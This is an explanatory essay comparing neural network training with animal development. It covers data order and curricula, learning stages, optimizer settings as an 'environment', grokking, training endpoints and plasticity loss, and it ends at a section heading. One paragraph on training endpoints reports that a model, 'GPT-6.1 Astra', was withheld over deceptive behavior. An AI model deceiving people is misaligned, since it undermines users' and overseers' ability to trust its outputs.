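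For networks, researchers could train the same small transformer on the same text with backpropagation and with a more local rule, using several seeds for each, and compare checkpoints with equal loss. If the previous-token heads and the induction circuit form in the same order under both rules, the stages do not depend on how backpropagation delivers its corrections, and this difference from embryos barely weakens the comparison. If the order changes, the stages are partly a product of backpropagation, and embryonic development is no reason to expect them. The local rule might never train the transformer well enough to form an induction circuit, and then the experiment could compare only the earlier stages.

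## Who decides the order of experience

Engineers usually choose the examples for a neural network's training run and shuffle them. An embryo produces its own sequence of signals, such as the contact with the future retina that starts lens formation. After birth, an animal's growing abilities change what it sees and hears, which affects what it learns next.

In mammals, waves of spontaneous activity spread across the retina before the animal can see. Neighbouring cells become active together, which helps the nerve fibres from the eye form an orderly map in the brain. When researchers disrupt the waves in mice, the map is less precise.

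The developmental psychologist Linda Smith and her colleagues argued in 2018 that infants create their own curriculum. Recordings from head-mounted cameras show that very young babies often see faces close up. Older infants, who can sit up and reach for things, see more hands and objects. Adults also determine much of what babies see. For example, babies see close faces partly because people lean over them.

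### Order and composition

The composition of training data is which examples it contains and how often each one occurs, while the order is when each one appears during training. A team that adds mathematics examples at the end of training changes both, so a better result would not show that the order mattered.

A network with a single weight shows how order can matter by itself. Let w start at 0, and let the loss on each example be ½(w − t)², where t is that example's target. The gradient is w − t, so each step moves w a fraction η, the learning rate, of the way to the target. Suppose two examples have targets 1 and 0. With η = 0.5, training on target 1 and then target 0 moves w to 0.5 and then back to 0.25. In the opposite order, w stays at 0 and then moves to 0.5. With η = 0.01, the two orders end at 0.0099 and 0.01, a difference of 0.0001. In general, they end at η − η² and η, so the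 gap is the square of the learning rate.

When steps are small, swapping two neighbouring examples changes little, but it can still matter which half of the data comes first. Suppose η = 0.01 and there are 100 examples with target 1 and 100 with target 0. If all the 1s come first, w ends at 0.23, and if all the 0s come first, it ends at 0.63. If the targets alternate, w ends at 0.431 or 0.435, depending on which comes first. Shuffling is more like alternating, so by this reasoning two shuffles of the same data should give similar networks, while sorting the data could give a substantially different one.

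### Curricula for language models

A curriculum is a deliberate order for the training data, often from easy to hard. If the mix of data stays the same, changing the order can have very little effect. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) reports an experiment with the same warm-up data in three orders. The models' perplexities (e raised to the power of the loss) were 7.669, 7.687 and 7.702, so the best and worst orders differed by 0.4 percent.

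Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues trained more than 200 models on up to 100 billion tokens for *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025). For three of their curricula, they took the data the model had seen by its best checkpoint, shuffled it and trained again. The shuffled models beat a baseline trained on all the data in random order, which suggests that leaving out the most difficult text helped. Models that saw the same data in curriculum order did better still, though the comparison somewhat favours them because the team chose the stopping point at which they did best.

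A curriculum can change particular skills much more than the overall result. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained models with 14 million to 1 billion weights on 300 billion tokens. They sorted fixed samples of the text by how common the words are, the age at which people learn them, or how varied the verbs are. Compared with random order, sorting by verb variety improved accuracy on one kind of wh-question by about 9 percentage points on average, but the gain disappeared in models with 410 million weights. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at least" and "at most" by about 14 points.

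Even here, order and composition are hard to separate completely. All the runs used the same samples, but sorting them by word frequency put more of the computer code early and more of the general web text late, so the mix of sources changed during training.

Elgaar and Amiri also looked for stages by fitting a statistical model with five states to 14 measurements of the weights at each checkpoint. In their smallest language models, training runs with different text orders passed through the same sequence of states but spent different amounts of time in each. With only five states, the statistical model may have missed smaller differences. Still, the result suggests that rearranging the text affects the pace of training more than the sequence of stages.

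Some reports of larger effects are harder to interpret. *ZGCM-1* (2026) compares two runs of a model with 7 billion weights, each on 10 billion tokens. Sorting ordinary text from simple to complex vocabulary reduced the error on code from 1.99 to 0.81 bits per byte, while errors on three general benchmarks rose by 0.03 to 0.09. But the team removed documents with extreme scores from the sorted run, so the two runs did not use quite the same data. The team also left the code unsorted, so the large improvement on code is hard to explain. In *Puro-2B* (2026), a curriculum raised the benchmark score from 55.99 to 57.17, though the team thinks leaked benchmark questions in the later data may account for some of the gain.

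Gains can be bigger when data is scarce. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) orders examples by their estimated influence on the model and reports improvements over random order of up to 12.42 percentage points for one type of model and 4.62 for another. The team suggests that these curricula may work because of how training behaves, rather than because they resemble child development.

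The best order can also depend on the learning rate, which engineers usually lower during training. In the one-weight example with a constant η of 0.5, target 1 has more influence when it comes last. If η is 0.5 for the first step and 0.1 for the second, target 1 has more influence when it comes first, with w ending at 0.45 rather than 0.1. *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of conflict to explain why earlier curricula brought only limited gains. If the best data comes last, the steps are by then too small to make full use of it.

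*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports the same reversal in language models across more than 250 runs. The team kept the amounts of general web text and mathematical text fixed in the last phase of training. When the learning rate fell during this phase, introducing the mathematics earlier and mixing it with web text gave a lower loss on mathematics. When the learning rate stayed constant, saving all the mathematics for the end worked better. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) also reports that high-quality data can work best well before the end of a run. Studies that disagree about curricula may therefore differ mainly in their learning rates, as *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (2026) argues.

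Early data can also interfere with later learning. According to *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), models with 100 million to 1 billion weights learned English less well if they had first trained on code, mathematics or another language. Training on English first had a similar effect on how well they later learned specialized text.

The order of training data clearly affects neural networks, but most of these effects are modest. In an embryo, timing can determine whether a signal has any effect, because many tissues can respond to a given signal only for a limited time.

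### A regular order without a curriculum

Embryos form their parts in a reliable sequence. Language models also learn skills in a fairly regular order, even when nobody has arranged their training text to teach them that way. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, designed 91 tasks, such as copying a string, forming a plural or translating a word. They tested checkpoints of ten models from the OLMo, LLM360 and Pythia families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, and recorded when each model first reached 80 percent accuracy on each task.

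They compared these orders using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Across all 45 pairs of models, the correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. Two LLM360 models had a correlation of 0.87, although one was trained mainly on natural language and the other on a mixture with much more code.

Liu and colleagues call this regularity an implicit curriculum. They also predicted that models would learn a combined task no earlier than its parts. Turning "run" into "RUNNING", for example, requires both the -ing form and capital letters. The prediction held in 54 of 76 cases. Models learned the combined task before one of its parts in 19 cases and before both in three. This is only moderate support, since the team counted ties as successes and used about 20 checkpoints per model.

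The agreement between models depends on how one defines learning. When Liu and colleagues instead recorded when a model reached a set fraction of its own best score, the mean correlation fell to about 0.5, and the lowest was 0.08. They argue that a weak model can pass this kind of threshold without being able to do the task. But a fixed threshold also has a weakness, because any task that a model never learns goes at the end of its order, which raises the correlation if the models fail at the same tasks. Some of the agreement may mean only that certain tasks are harder for every model.

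*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examines 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, trained on two collections of text. It reports that the models' predictions change in regular phases. At first, the predictions increasingly follow how common each word is. They then depend more on the words just before it, initially on short sequences and later on longer ones, before the changes slow down. Hoogland and colleagues' small language model followed a similar course.

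How common a word is, how likely it is after the previous four words, and how close its meaning is to the context together explained up to 98 percent of the variation in the log-probabilities that a model gave to words. After the earliest training steps, they always explained at least half. The phases appeared in every model, although their timing varied.

Michaelov and colleagues also trained three architectures, a transformer and two alternatives, with six seeds each. For each seed, all three saw the same text at the same steps. From step 80 onwards, the correlation between the models' predictions was at least 0.93, both across seeds and across architectures. The models were small and trained for only 4,000 steps, so these results cover only early training. The team suggests that next-word prediction may be the main cause of the phases.

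Ordinary reasoning about gradients predicts much of this. Suppose two weights each have the loss from the earlier example and a target of 1, and that 10 percent of examples affect the first weight while 1 percent affect the second. With η = 0.01, after 2,000 shuffled examples the first weight has taken about 200 steps and reached 0.87, while the second has taken about 20 and reached 0.18. Networks therefore learn common patterns before equally simple rare ones in almost any shuffle. The regular order is a real similarity between embryos and networks, but weak evidence that they share a mechanism.

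The gradient also shrinks as a weight approaches its target, so examples the network already predicts well change it very little. What the network has learned therefore affects which examples it learns from but not which examples it receives, whereas an infant's abilities affect both.

### Changing the data to change the structure

Because engineers control the data, they can test what a structure needs in order to form. *Patterning* does this with susceptibilities, which measure how each attention head bears on each prediction. If χ is the table of susceptibilities, a small change dh in the weighting of the data should shift measurements of the network's structure by

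dμ = χ dh

The method starts with the desired shift dμ and works backwards to the change in data that should produce it.

The team first applied the method to the induction circuit in the three-million-weight language model. The researchers multiplied the loss on tokens that strongly complete repeated patterns by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each setting. At 0, induction heads hardly formed, while at 2 and 4 they formed earlier and became stronger. Models with the normal weighting of 1 typically had one induction head, and models with a weighting of 4 often had three. The result at 0 is roughly what would be expected without any theory, because that setting removes much of the gradient that would build the circuit.

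A harder test used small transformers trained to classify whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order. A model could therefore classify every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. A model that checks the nesting would reject the omitted strings, while one that only compares counts would accept them. Across 100 models trained on the original data, mean accuracy on these strings was 0.310.

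The team then changed the training data to alter each method's local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. To make checking the nesting more complex, it added strings that would be correctly nested without their last two closing parentheses. The mean accuracy of 100 new models fell to 0.004, and all of them used counting. The team also added strings in which the counts differed by two, intending to make counting more complex. These raised the mean accuracy to 0.497, but both methods became simpler, and checking the nesting became much simpler.

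Both methods classify all the added strings the same way, so the new data favoured one method without directly contradicting the other. This is better evidence for the approach than the induction experiment. Adding strings chosen by a simpler rule would show how much the susceptibilities contributed. Calculating the susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

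*Patterning* compares these changes in the data to morphogens, because a small change in a cell's chemical surroundings at the right time can have a large effect on its fate. But its experiments changed the data from the start of training, so they varied the composition and not the timing. To test the comparison, researchers could increase the weight of repeated patterns for 1,000 steps at different points in otherwise identical runs. If the increase has a lasting effect on the induction circuit only when it comes shortly before the circuit normally forms, timing matters much as it does for a morphogen. If the effect is similar at every point, the total amount of such data probably matters more than timing.

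Embryologists have some of the same control. They can add a morphogen to a tissue, move cells to a new place or raise animals in the dark. But an embryo keeps producing its own signals and a young animal moves around, so researchers cannot set the whole sequence of experience. Engineers can choose every training batch, but what they learn about the effects of order may not apply to an animal whose behaviour affects what it experiences.

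In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether it matters if an animal's own movement produces what it sees. They attached pairs of kittens to a carousel so that one kitten's walking also carried the other around. The two kittens in each pair saw much the same things, but the passive kittens at first failed tests of visually guided movement that the active ones passed.

### When a model produces its own data

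In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a score and learns to favour actions that score well. Its actions affect the data it receives next, as the active kitten's did. In 2021, Georg Ostrovski and colleagues ran a similar experiment with networks that played Atari games. They trained a second, passive network on the data from the first one's play. The passive network usually played much worse, although it received the same data in the same order.

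Post-training of chatbots often includes reinforcement learning. Some methods generate several answers to each question and adjust the weights according to which answers scored better than the others. When all the answers get the same score, the comparison gives no direction for learning. Suppose that a model gives eight answers to a question, each with a probability p of being correct. The chance that they include both right and wrong answers is

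1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is 99 percent when p = 0.5, but only 8 percent when p is 0.01 or 0.99. The model therefore learns mostly from questions of intermediate difficulty, and as it improves, harder questions come into that range. Engineers still choose the questions and the scoring, much as adults choose many of an infant's surroundings. In this phase, infants and networks differ in degree. In ordinary pre-training, by contrast, what the model has learned does not affect which batch comes next.

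## Whether optimizer settings are an environment

Besides the data, engineers choose the optimizer's settings. The main ones are the learning rate, the batch size, the weight decay (how much each step shrinks the weights towards zero) and the type of optimizer. An embryo has no such settings, but the temperature and nutrient supply during its development can change the resulting animal. Optimizer settings might therefore be a network's counterpart to an environment.

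### Temperature and the sex of turtles

Biologists describe an environment's effects with a reaction norm, the range of outcomes that one genotype produces across different environments. In a standard example, the eggs of a turtle called the red-eared slider all become male at 26 °C and all become female at 31 °C. Singh, Das and Rhen (2020), in *Embryonic Temperature Programs Phenotype in Reptiles*, report that 28.2 °C gives equal numbers of males and females in snapping turtles from Minnesota. Snapping turtles from further south produce females at low and high temperatures and males in between, so the two populations have different reaction norms.

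Temperature varies smoothly, but a turtle normally develops either testes or ovaries. Singh and colleagues explain this with a threshold. Warmth increases production of an enzyme that makes estrogen, and the embryo develops ovaries if estrogen rises above a certain level.

A reaction norm, strictly defined, belongs to a single genotype, and *Male production in green sea turtles under a feminizing climate* notes that its turtle curve combines many genotypes. Engineers can meet the strict definition more easily because they can start any number of runs from identical weights. The matching claim for networks is that one architecture trained on one dataset produces different outcomes under different optimizer settings.

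### Settings inside the update rule

The effect of temperature on a turtle embryo's sex depends on the embryo's genes, so evolution can change that effect. Snapping turtles have two versions of a gene called *Cirbp*, and only one becomes more active at a temperature that produces females. After 2.5 days at such a temperature, embryos with two copies of the sensitive version were four times as likely to develop ovaries as embryos with one copy, which were four times as likely as embryos with none. In red-eared sliders, *An epigenetic toolbox for conservation biologists* reports that male embryos become female when researchers reduce the activity of another gene, *Kdm6b*.

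The learning rate η is a factor in the update rule, and no part of an ordinary network detects η and responds to it. Engineers can give different groups of weights different settings, but each setting applies to every weight in its group at every step, on a schedule they usually fix in advance. By contrast, *Post-Transcriptional Mechanisms Respond Rapidly to Ecologically Relevant Thermal Fluctuations* describes nest temperatures that vary over days and seasons but affect the embryo's sex only during certain periods.

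Temperature also acts on an embryo directly, which narrows this difference. According to Singh and colleagues, a rise of 10 °C typically makes biological processes two to three times as fast. If the factor is two, warming an egg from 26 to 31 °C makes them √2 times as fast, or about 41 percent faster. This happens throughout the embryo without any sensor, much as a higher learning rate enlarges every weight change. But temperature affects more than speed, since hatchlings from eggs kept at different temperatures also differ in size, shape and behaviour.

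### Which solutions a learning rate allows

A learning rate can determine whether training converges as well as how fast. The loss L = 5w² has its minimum at w = 0 and a curvature (second derivative) of 10. Its gradient is 10w, so each step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − 10η. With η = 0.19, the factor is −0.9. The weight crosses the minimum at every step but lands closer to it, and after 20 steps it is 12 percent of its original value. With η = 0.21, the factor is −1.1, and after 20 steps the weight is 6.7 times its original value.

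Training on a quadratic generally diverges when the curvature exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.21, a weight can settle only in valleys with a curvature below about 9.5. The learning rate therefore helps determine which solutions training can settle in.

Real networks can keep training at this limit without diverging. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks on the whole dataset at every step and tracked the maximum curvature of the loss. It usually rose to about 2/η and then stayed at or just above that value. The loss fluctuated from step to step but kept falling over time. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300, the curvature immediately began to rise again, until it reached the new limit.

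A loss of ½sw², where s and w are weights, shows how a network can avoid diverging. The curvature in the direction of w is s, and the gradient for s is w²/2. If η = 0.1 and s is slightly above the limit of 20, w swings back and forth by increasing amounts. When the size of w reaches 1, a step lowers s by 0.05. Once s falls below 20, the swings shrink. *Edge Flow* (2026) models this self-stabilization in larger networks, where the curvature can overshoot the limit and oscillate before it settles.

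This resembles an organism adjusting to its surroundings, but the adjustment follows from the shape of the loss and needs no mechanism that evolved to produce it. It also doesn't keep the outcome the same, because different learning rates leave the network with different curvatures. Cohen and colleagues did not know whether sharply curved solutions differ from flatter ones in any important way. With small batches, the curvature does not level off at a fixed value, but larger steps and smaller batches still tend to keep it lower.

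### Whether optimizers change what a network learns

*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) compares what networks learn under different optimizers. The team trained small networks on three versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another, using SGD (plain stochastic gradient descent), AdamW (a version of Adam with weight decay) or Shampoo, which takes into account how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. In each of ten trials, all three networks started from the same weights. The networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier tasks, and their internal representations used fewer dimensions. The team tuned the settings separately for each optimizer, so the results compare three well-tuned combinations of optimizer and settings. They use the experiment to illustrate their argument that an architecture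 limits what a network can represent, and the optimizer further limits what training can reach.

Muon, a newer optimizer, changes the order in which a network learns. Suppose the gradient for a block of weights combines two independent patterns with strengths of 10 and 1. SGD moves the weights ten times as far along the first pattern as along the second, while Muon moves them about equally far along both. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows mathematically that in simple networks, gradient descent learns such patterns one by one, strongest first, while a simplified Muon learns them all at once.

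They tested the consequences by training small transformers, one with SGD and one with Muon, to count around a circle of eight numbers. The training sequences moved forward by 1, 2 or 3 places or backward by 1 or 3, so neither network had seen the test sequences, which moved backward by 2. The SGD network predicted these nearly as well as sequences that moved forward by 2, but the Muon network did poorly. The SGD network relied more on one of its two attention heads, while the Muon network used both more equally. In further experiments, changing the order of the data did not remove Muon's disadvantage, but controlling the order in which the weights learned helped.

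The advantage depends on the data. In another experiment, each picture of a digit also contained a pixel whose position identified the digit. SGD learned to recognize the digits themselves better than Muon did when the pixel was faint, but Muon did better when it was bright. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that Muon and Adam both did well on common classes but that Muon did better on rare ones.

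### The timing of sudden generalization

Some networks fit their training examples early but begin to answer new ones correctly only much later, and suddenly. Researchers call this grokking. In *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (2025), grokking took an average of 102.89 passes through the data with Muon and 153.09 with AdamW.

Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, examined this result more closely. In one experiment, he trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 97 at three learning rates, with four seeds per rate. The table gives the average number of steps until accuracy on new examples first reached 95 percent, and until it stayed at or above that level for the rest of training.

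| Learning rate | AdamW, first reached | Muon, first reached | AdamW, stayed | Muon, stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 6,750 (three of four seeds) | 5,481 | 7,633 | 5,481 |
| 0.001 | 2,381 | 1,856 | 6,044 | 4,744 |
| 0.003 | 838 | 881 | 7,769 | 6,631 |

Muon reached 95 percent sooner than AdamW at the two lower learning rates, but the small difference at the highest rate could be chance. Raising the rate from 0.001 to 0.003 brought both optimizers to 95 percent sooner, but they took longer to reach the point where they stayed above it. That second measure of time is unreliable, however. In a separate experiment with five seeds at a rate of 0.001, Muon first reached 95 percent after 1,856 steps on average and stayed above it from then on. The task also matters, because Muon was slower than AdamW at subtraction.

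The finished networks also differed internally. At the point of grokking, the largest singular value, which measures how strongly a weight matrix can amplify a signal, was 5.5 with Muon and 15.9 with AdamW. The embedding (the weights that represent the input numbers) was concentrated on a few frequencies in the AdamW network and spread over many in the Muon network. Muon updated only the hidden layers, and AdamW trained the embedding in both networks, so the choice of optimizer for the hidden layers changed what the embedding learned.

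*Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) also found that Muon was usually faster, with a median of 5,400 steps against 8,300 for AdamW. But its Muon runs were the unstable ones. On a subtraction task, accuracy with Muon fell below 95 percent at 18 later checks, once to 1.52 percent, while accuracy with AdamW never fell below 95 percent. The conflict with the five-seed result shows that a comparison at a single setting can establish little about an optimizer.

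The sharpest contrast is between two settings of one optimizer. Adam normally averages information from many past gradients. Without that averaging, it becomes SignGD, which uses only the sign of each weight's current gradient. In *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), SignGD without weight decay reached about 90 percent accuracy on new examples in a grokking task, while ordinary Adam ended near zero after the same 10,000 steps. The outcome looks almost as binary as a turtle's sex, although Adam might have generalized with more training.

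### Hormones as conditions of development

The best reply to the objection about the update rule is that biologists also treat some internal parameters, such as hormone levels, as conditions of development. In *Estrogen receptor and temperature independently influence sex determination in the red-eared slider*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) injected estradiol, a form of estrogen, into eggs at 26 °C, and all 64 embryos they examined became female. Researchers could plot sex against the dose of estradiol just as they plot it against temperature. They can likewise plot a network's properties against its learning rate, even though that rate is part of the update rule.

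The reply justifies drawing the curve, but it doesn't make the settings an environment in every respect. Estradiol still acts through the embryo's own receptors. When the team injected estradiol and also blocked three types of receptor, half of the embryos became male. A learning rate doesn't act through receptors, so conclusions about how an organism detects and responds to its surroundings don't apply to η.

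An egg and its incubator are separate objects, but whether a property of a network belongs to the optimizer or the architecture can be arbitrary. Pascanu and colleagues discuss this as an objection to their own position. Suppose engineers replace a positive weight w with v² and train v by gradient descent. If the gradient for w is g, the gradient for v is 2vg, so a small step changes v by −2ηvg. This changes w by about 2v times as much, or −4ηwg. Training w directly with a learning rate of 4ηw would have nearly the same effect, so the change can be described as one to the architecture or to the optimizer.

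### What a reaction-norm experiment would measure

*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (Lee and Lee, 2026) is the closest thing to a reaction-norm experiment on networks. Lee and Lee trained an image classifier from the same starting weights with ten optimizers and a wide range of learning rates, for 200,000 steps per run. Some of the optimizers use momentum, which can make steady movement ten times as fast. After they corrected for this, the loss and curvature curves for all ten optimizers nearly coincided at low learning rates. At high rates, each optimizer held the curvature at its own limit.

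The low-rate result does not show that the choice of optimizer rarely matters. At the lowest rates, the loss hardly fell, so the networks had little chance to learn different things. The experiment also left out Adam and Muon, and it measured loss and curvature rather than circuits or behaviour. Two other architectures gave differently shaped curves, much as different genotypes have different reaction norms.

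No published experiment seems to have measured a reaction norm for the internal structure of a language model. Researchers could measure one by training the small transformer from the embryology study with every combination of three optimizers, four learning rates, two levels of weight decay and five seeds, which makes 120 runs. For each run, they would record when the induction circuit forms, which heads it uses and how the model handles unfamiliar text. They should compare checkpoints with equal loss, since comparing them at the same step would mix differences in structure with differences in how fast the models learn.

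If checkpoints with equal loss have the same structure at every learning rate, then the learning rate changes only how fast the circuit forms, as warmth changes the speed of an embryo's reactions. If a different circuit forms in most seeds above some threshold learning rate, the effect would be more like that of temperature on the sex of many turtles. Researchers would then need to check whether the 2/η limit on curvature already predicts that threshold, because if it does, the comparison with an environment would add nothing.

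## Whether development and training have an endpoint

A chick grows into a hen or a cock, as its ancestors have for thousands of generations, so biologists can judge an embryo by the adult it should become. There seems to be no such standard for a network, because engineers stop training when the budget runs out, when a planned schedule is complete or when the network reaches a score they wanted.

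### How a training run ends

Engineers usually fix the length of pre-training in advance. A common estimate is that pre-training takes 6ND operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. A budget of 10²¹ operations would train 2.9 billion weights on 58 billion tokens, or 1 billion weights on 167 billion. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) found that a given budget produces the lowest loss at about 20 tokens per weight, as in the first option. Companies often train a smaller model on much more text because smaller models are cheaper to use.

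The loss itself gives no clear reason to stop. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For a model with 1 billion weights, the formula in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" gives a loss of 2.58 after 20 billion training tokens, 2.33 after 200 billion and 2.19 after 2 trillion. Later researchers revised the constants, but any curve of this form keeps falling, more and more slowly, as the number of tokens grows.

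Near the end of a run, the network can appear to settle because engineers lower the learning rate. Take the loss L = ½w², and suppose the choice of batch adds a random error with a variance of 1 to every gradient. The weight keeps moving around the minimum with a variance of η/(2 − η), so the average loss is 0.026 when η = 0.1 and 0.0025 when η = 0.01. Cutting the learning rate at any point in the run will therefore quickly lower the loss and make the weights move less. Hägele and colleagues used this effect in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024). They kept the learning rate constant in the main run and lowered it on branches that started at different points. The resulting models did about as well as models trained on schedules planned for the same length from the start.

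Hoogland and colleagues call the last of their five stages "final convergence", but it ends at step 50,000 because they stopped training there. They also note that in realistic language models the gradients never get close to zero.

The same weights usually go through several more phases of training. OLMo 2, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, is a well-documented example. The version with 7 billion weights first trained on about 4 trillion tokens. In the next phase, mid-training, the team trained three copies on 50 billion tokens of selected text, each in a different order, and lowered the learning rate to zero. They then averaged the copies' weights. Fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning followed. Each phase ended with its own final checkpoint, and the next phase changed those weights.

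A company can also reject a trained model and keep training it. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not meet safety standards, according to a New York Times report summarized in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026). OpenAI may train later models from the same base, according to *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (Origo, 2026). *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later, but does not identify its base model. If OpenAI did reuse the base, the cancelled model's weights were an intermediate checkpoint in a longer training process, even though the product was never released.

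### Animals without a final form

Many organisms don't have a fixed endpoint either. Lobsters and many fish keep growing after they start to reproduce, and a tree adds new branches and leaves throughout its life. A planarian, a kind of flatworm, can regrow its whole body from a small fragment. It shrinks when it starves and grows again when it finds food, keeping roughly the same proportions. Some planarians reproduce by tearing themselves in two, so an individual may never have been an embryo.

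Hydra, small freshwater relatives of jellyfish, continually replace their cells. Schaible and colleagues (2015) followed more than 2,000 of them for up to eight years and found that their risk of dying did not rise with age (*Constant mortality and fertility over age in Hydra*). Most animals do age, so they continue to change even after reaching a recognizable adult form.

Metamorphosis makes it harder to say which stage is the goal. A caterpillar feeds, moves and defends itself for weeks before it rebuilds most of its body into a moth's. Some adult mayflies live less than a day and cannot eat. If the endpoint were the form in which an animal spends most of its life, the mayfly's endpoint would be the larva.

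The zoologist Alessandro Minelli uses the term "adultocentrism" for the habit of treating the adult as the goal of development. In *The Development of Animal Form* (2003) and later work, he argues that this habit leads biologists to describe early structures by what they will become and to neglect the causes acting on them at the time. A cell in a larva divides because of its present state and surroundings, whether or not the result is useful to an adult. He also sees no good reason why the study of development should begin with an egg and end with an adult.

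Natural selection acts on the whole life cycle. Biologists who give the adult a special place can point out that in most species only adults reproduce, but an animal that starves as a larva leaves no descendants. Selection is therefore a reason to treat the cycle as the thing that recurs, with the adult as one part of it.

If researchers remove the glands that produce juvenile hormone from a young silkworm, it pupates early and becomes a miniature moth. Decaying the learning rate early similarly produces a finished model sooner. But the silkworm becomes a moth because it inherited processes that have produced moths before. A training run has no earlier life cycle to repeat, and engineers can redirect it by changing the data.

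### Learning after the training data are fitted

When a network's performance stops improving, it can be badly misleading to conclude that the network has matured. In 2022, Power and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic problems such as division modulo 97. In one run, accuracy on the training examples was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on new examples took almost a million steps to catch up. This delayed generalization was the original example of grokking. An observer at step 10,000 could have concluded that the network had finished learning and had only memorized its examples.

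In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a transformer learning to add numbers modulo 113 kept changing while its progress appeared to have stalled. It memorized its examples in the first 1,400 passes through the data, then built a general method over the next 8,000 while its accuracy on new examples stayed low. That accuracy rose sharply between about passes 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed the memorized answers.

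A network can also stop learning because of rounding errors, whether or not it has finished. Suppose a network with one weight is trained to get a single example right, with the loss L = ln(1 + e^(−w)). This loss has no minimum, because a larger w always lowers it. Starting from 0 with a learning rate of 1, w reaches about 4.6 after 100 steps and about 9.2 after 10,000. But computers store numbers with limited precision, so a small enough gradient can be rounded to zero. Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that such rounding errors can halt training after the network has fitted its examples but before it generalizes. When they changed the calculation to avoid the errors, networks grokked without weight decay.

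Large language models are usually trained on most of their text only once, so there is no single moment at which they have fitted all the data. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for a similar delay between memorization and generalization in checkpoints of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights. They report that different groups of examples move from memorization to generalization at different times. If so, some parts of a model may be late in their development while others have barely begun, and a single date of maturity would not describe any of them well.

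### Losing the ability to learn

Continued training can also make a network worse at learning, as Dohare and colleagues showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Nature, 2024). They trained an image classifier on a long sequence of tasks. In each task, it learned to distinguish two kinds of object, using 600 training pictures of each kind. The network kept its weights between tasks, except in the output layer, which the team reset. Accuracy on new pictures fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network. The team measured accuracy on the current task, so this decline differs from forgetting, which is a loss of accuracy on earlier tasks.

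In another experiment, an 18-layer network learned to recognize five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100, each time training further from its existing weights. At first it did better than networks that started from new random weights at each stage, but by 100 kinds its accuracy was about 5 percentage points lower than theirs.

Dohare and colleagues found that during the decline, weights grew larger, units carried more of the same information, and some units "died". A typical unit outputs max(0, z), where z is the sum of its weighted inputs plus a constant. If the constant is −5 and the weighted inputs never add up to more than 4, the output is always zero. The gradient for the unit's weights is then also zero, so the unit cannot recover unless its inputs change.

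Continual backpropagation counters plasticity loss, the decline in a network's ability to learn, by giving new random weights to a very small share of the least useful units at each step. With 500 eligible units and a replacement rate of one in 100,000 per step, it replaces one unit every 200 steps. With this method, the network kept its ability to learn over thousands of tasks. Simpler methods that keep the weights small also helped. Lyle and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, found that no single remedy worked in every case, but combining weight decay with layer normalization worked well in many. In 2025, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reported that replacing individual weights works better than replacing whole units in small networks and in networks with layer normalization.

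Continual backpropagation came from the idea that random starting weights help a network learn. Ordinary training supplies them only once, so an algorithm for endless learning should keep supplying them. This idea is simpler than an analogy with ageing, though calling the decline ageing seems natural, especially since hydra also replace their parts and do not appear to age. The method calls a unit "mature" once it has existed long enough to be eligible for replacement, which means only that a counter has passed a threshold. New units are protected until then because their outgoing weights start at zero, which makes them look useless.

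The term "ageing" would add something if it predicted that longer training does harm even when the task stays the same. The evidence on this is mixed. Dohare and colleagues changed the task repeatedly, so their results combine the effects of time and change. In 2020, Ash and Adams trained networks on half of a dataset and then on all of it. These networks often did worse on new examples than networks trained on the full dataset from the start. Both halves came from the same source, but the data still changed once. A cleaner test would train several networks for the same total number of steps, changing the task many times for some and never for others, and then teach them all the same new task. If the number of changes accounts for the whole decline, the decline is not due to the network's age in steps.

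### When more pre-training makes fine-tuning harder

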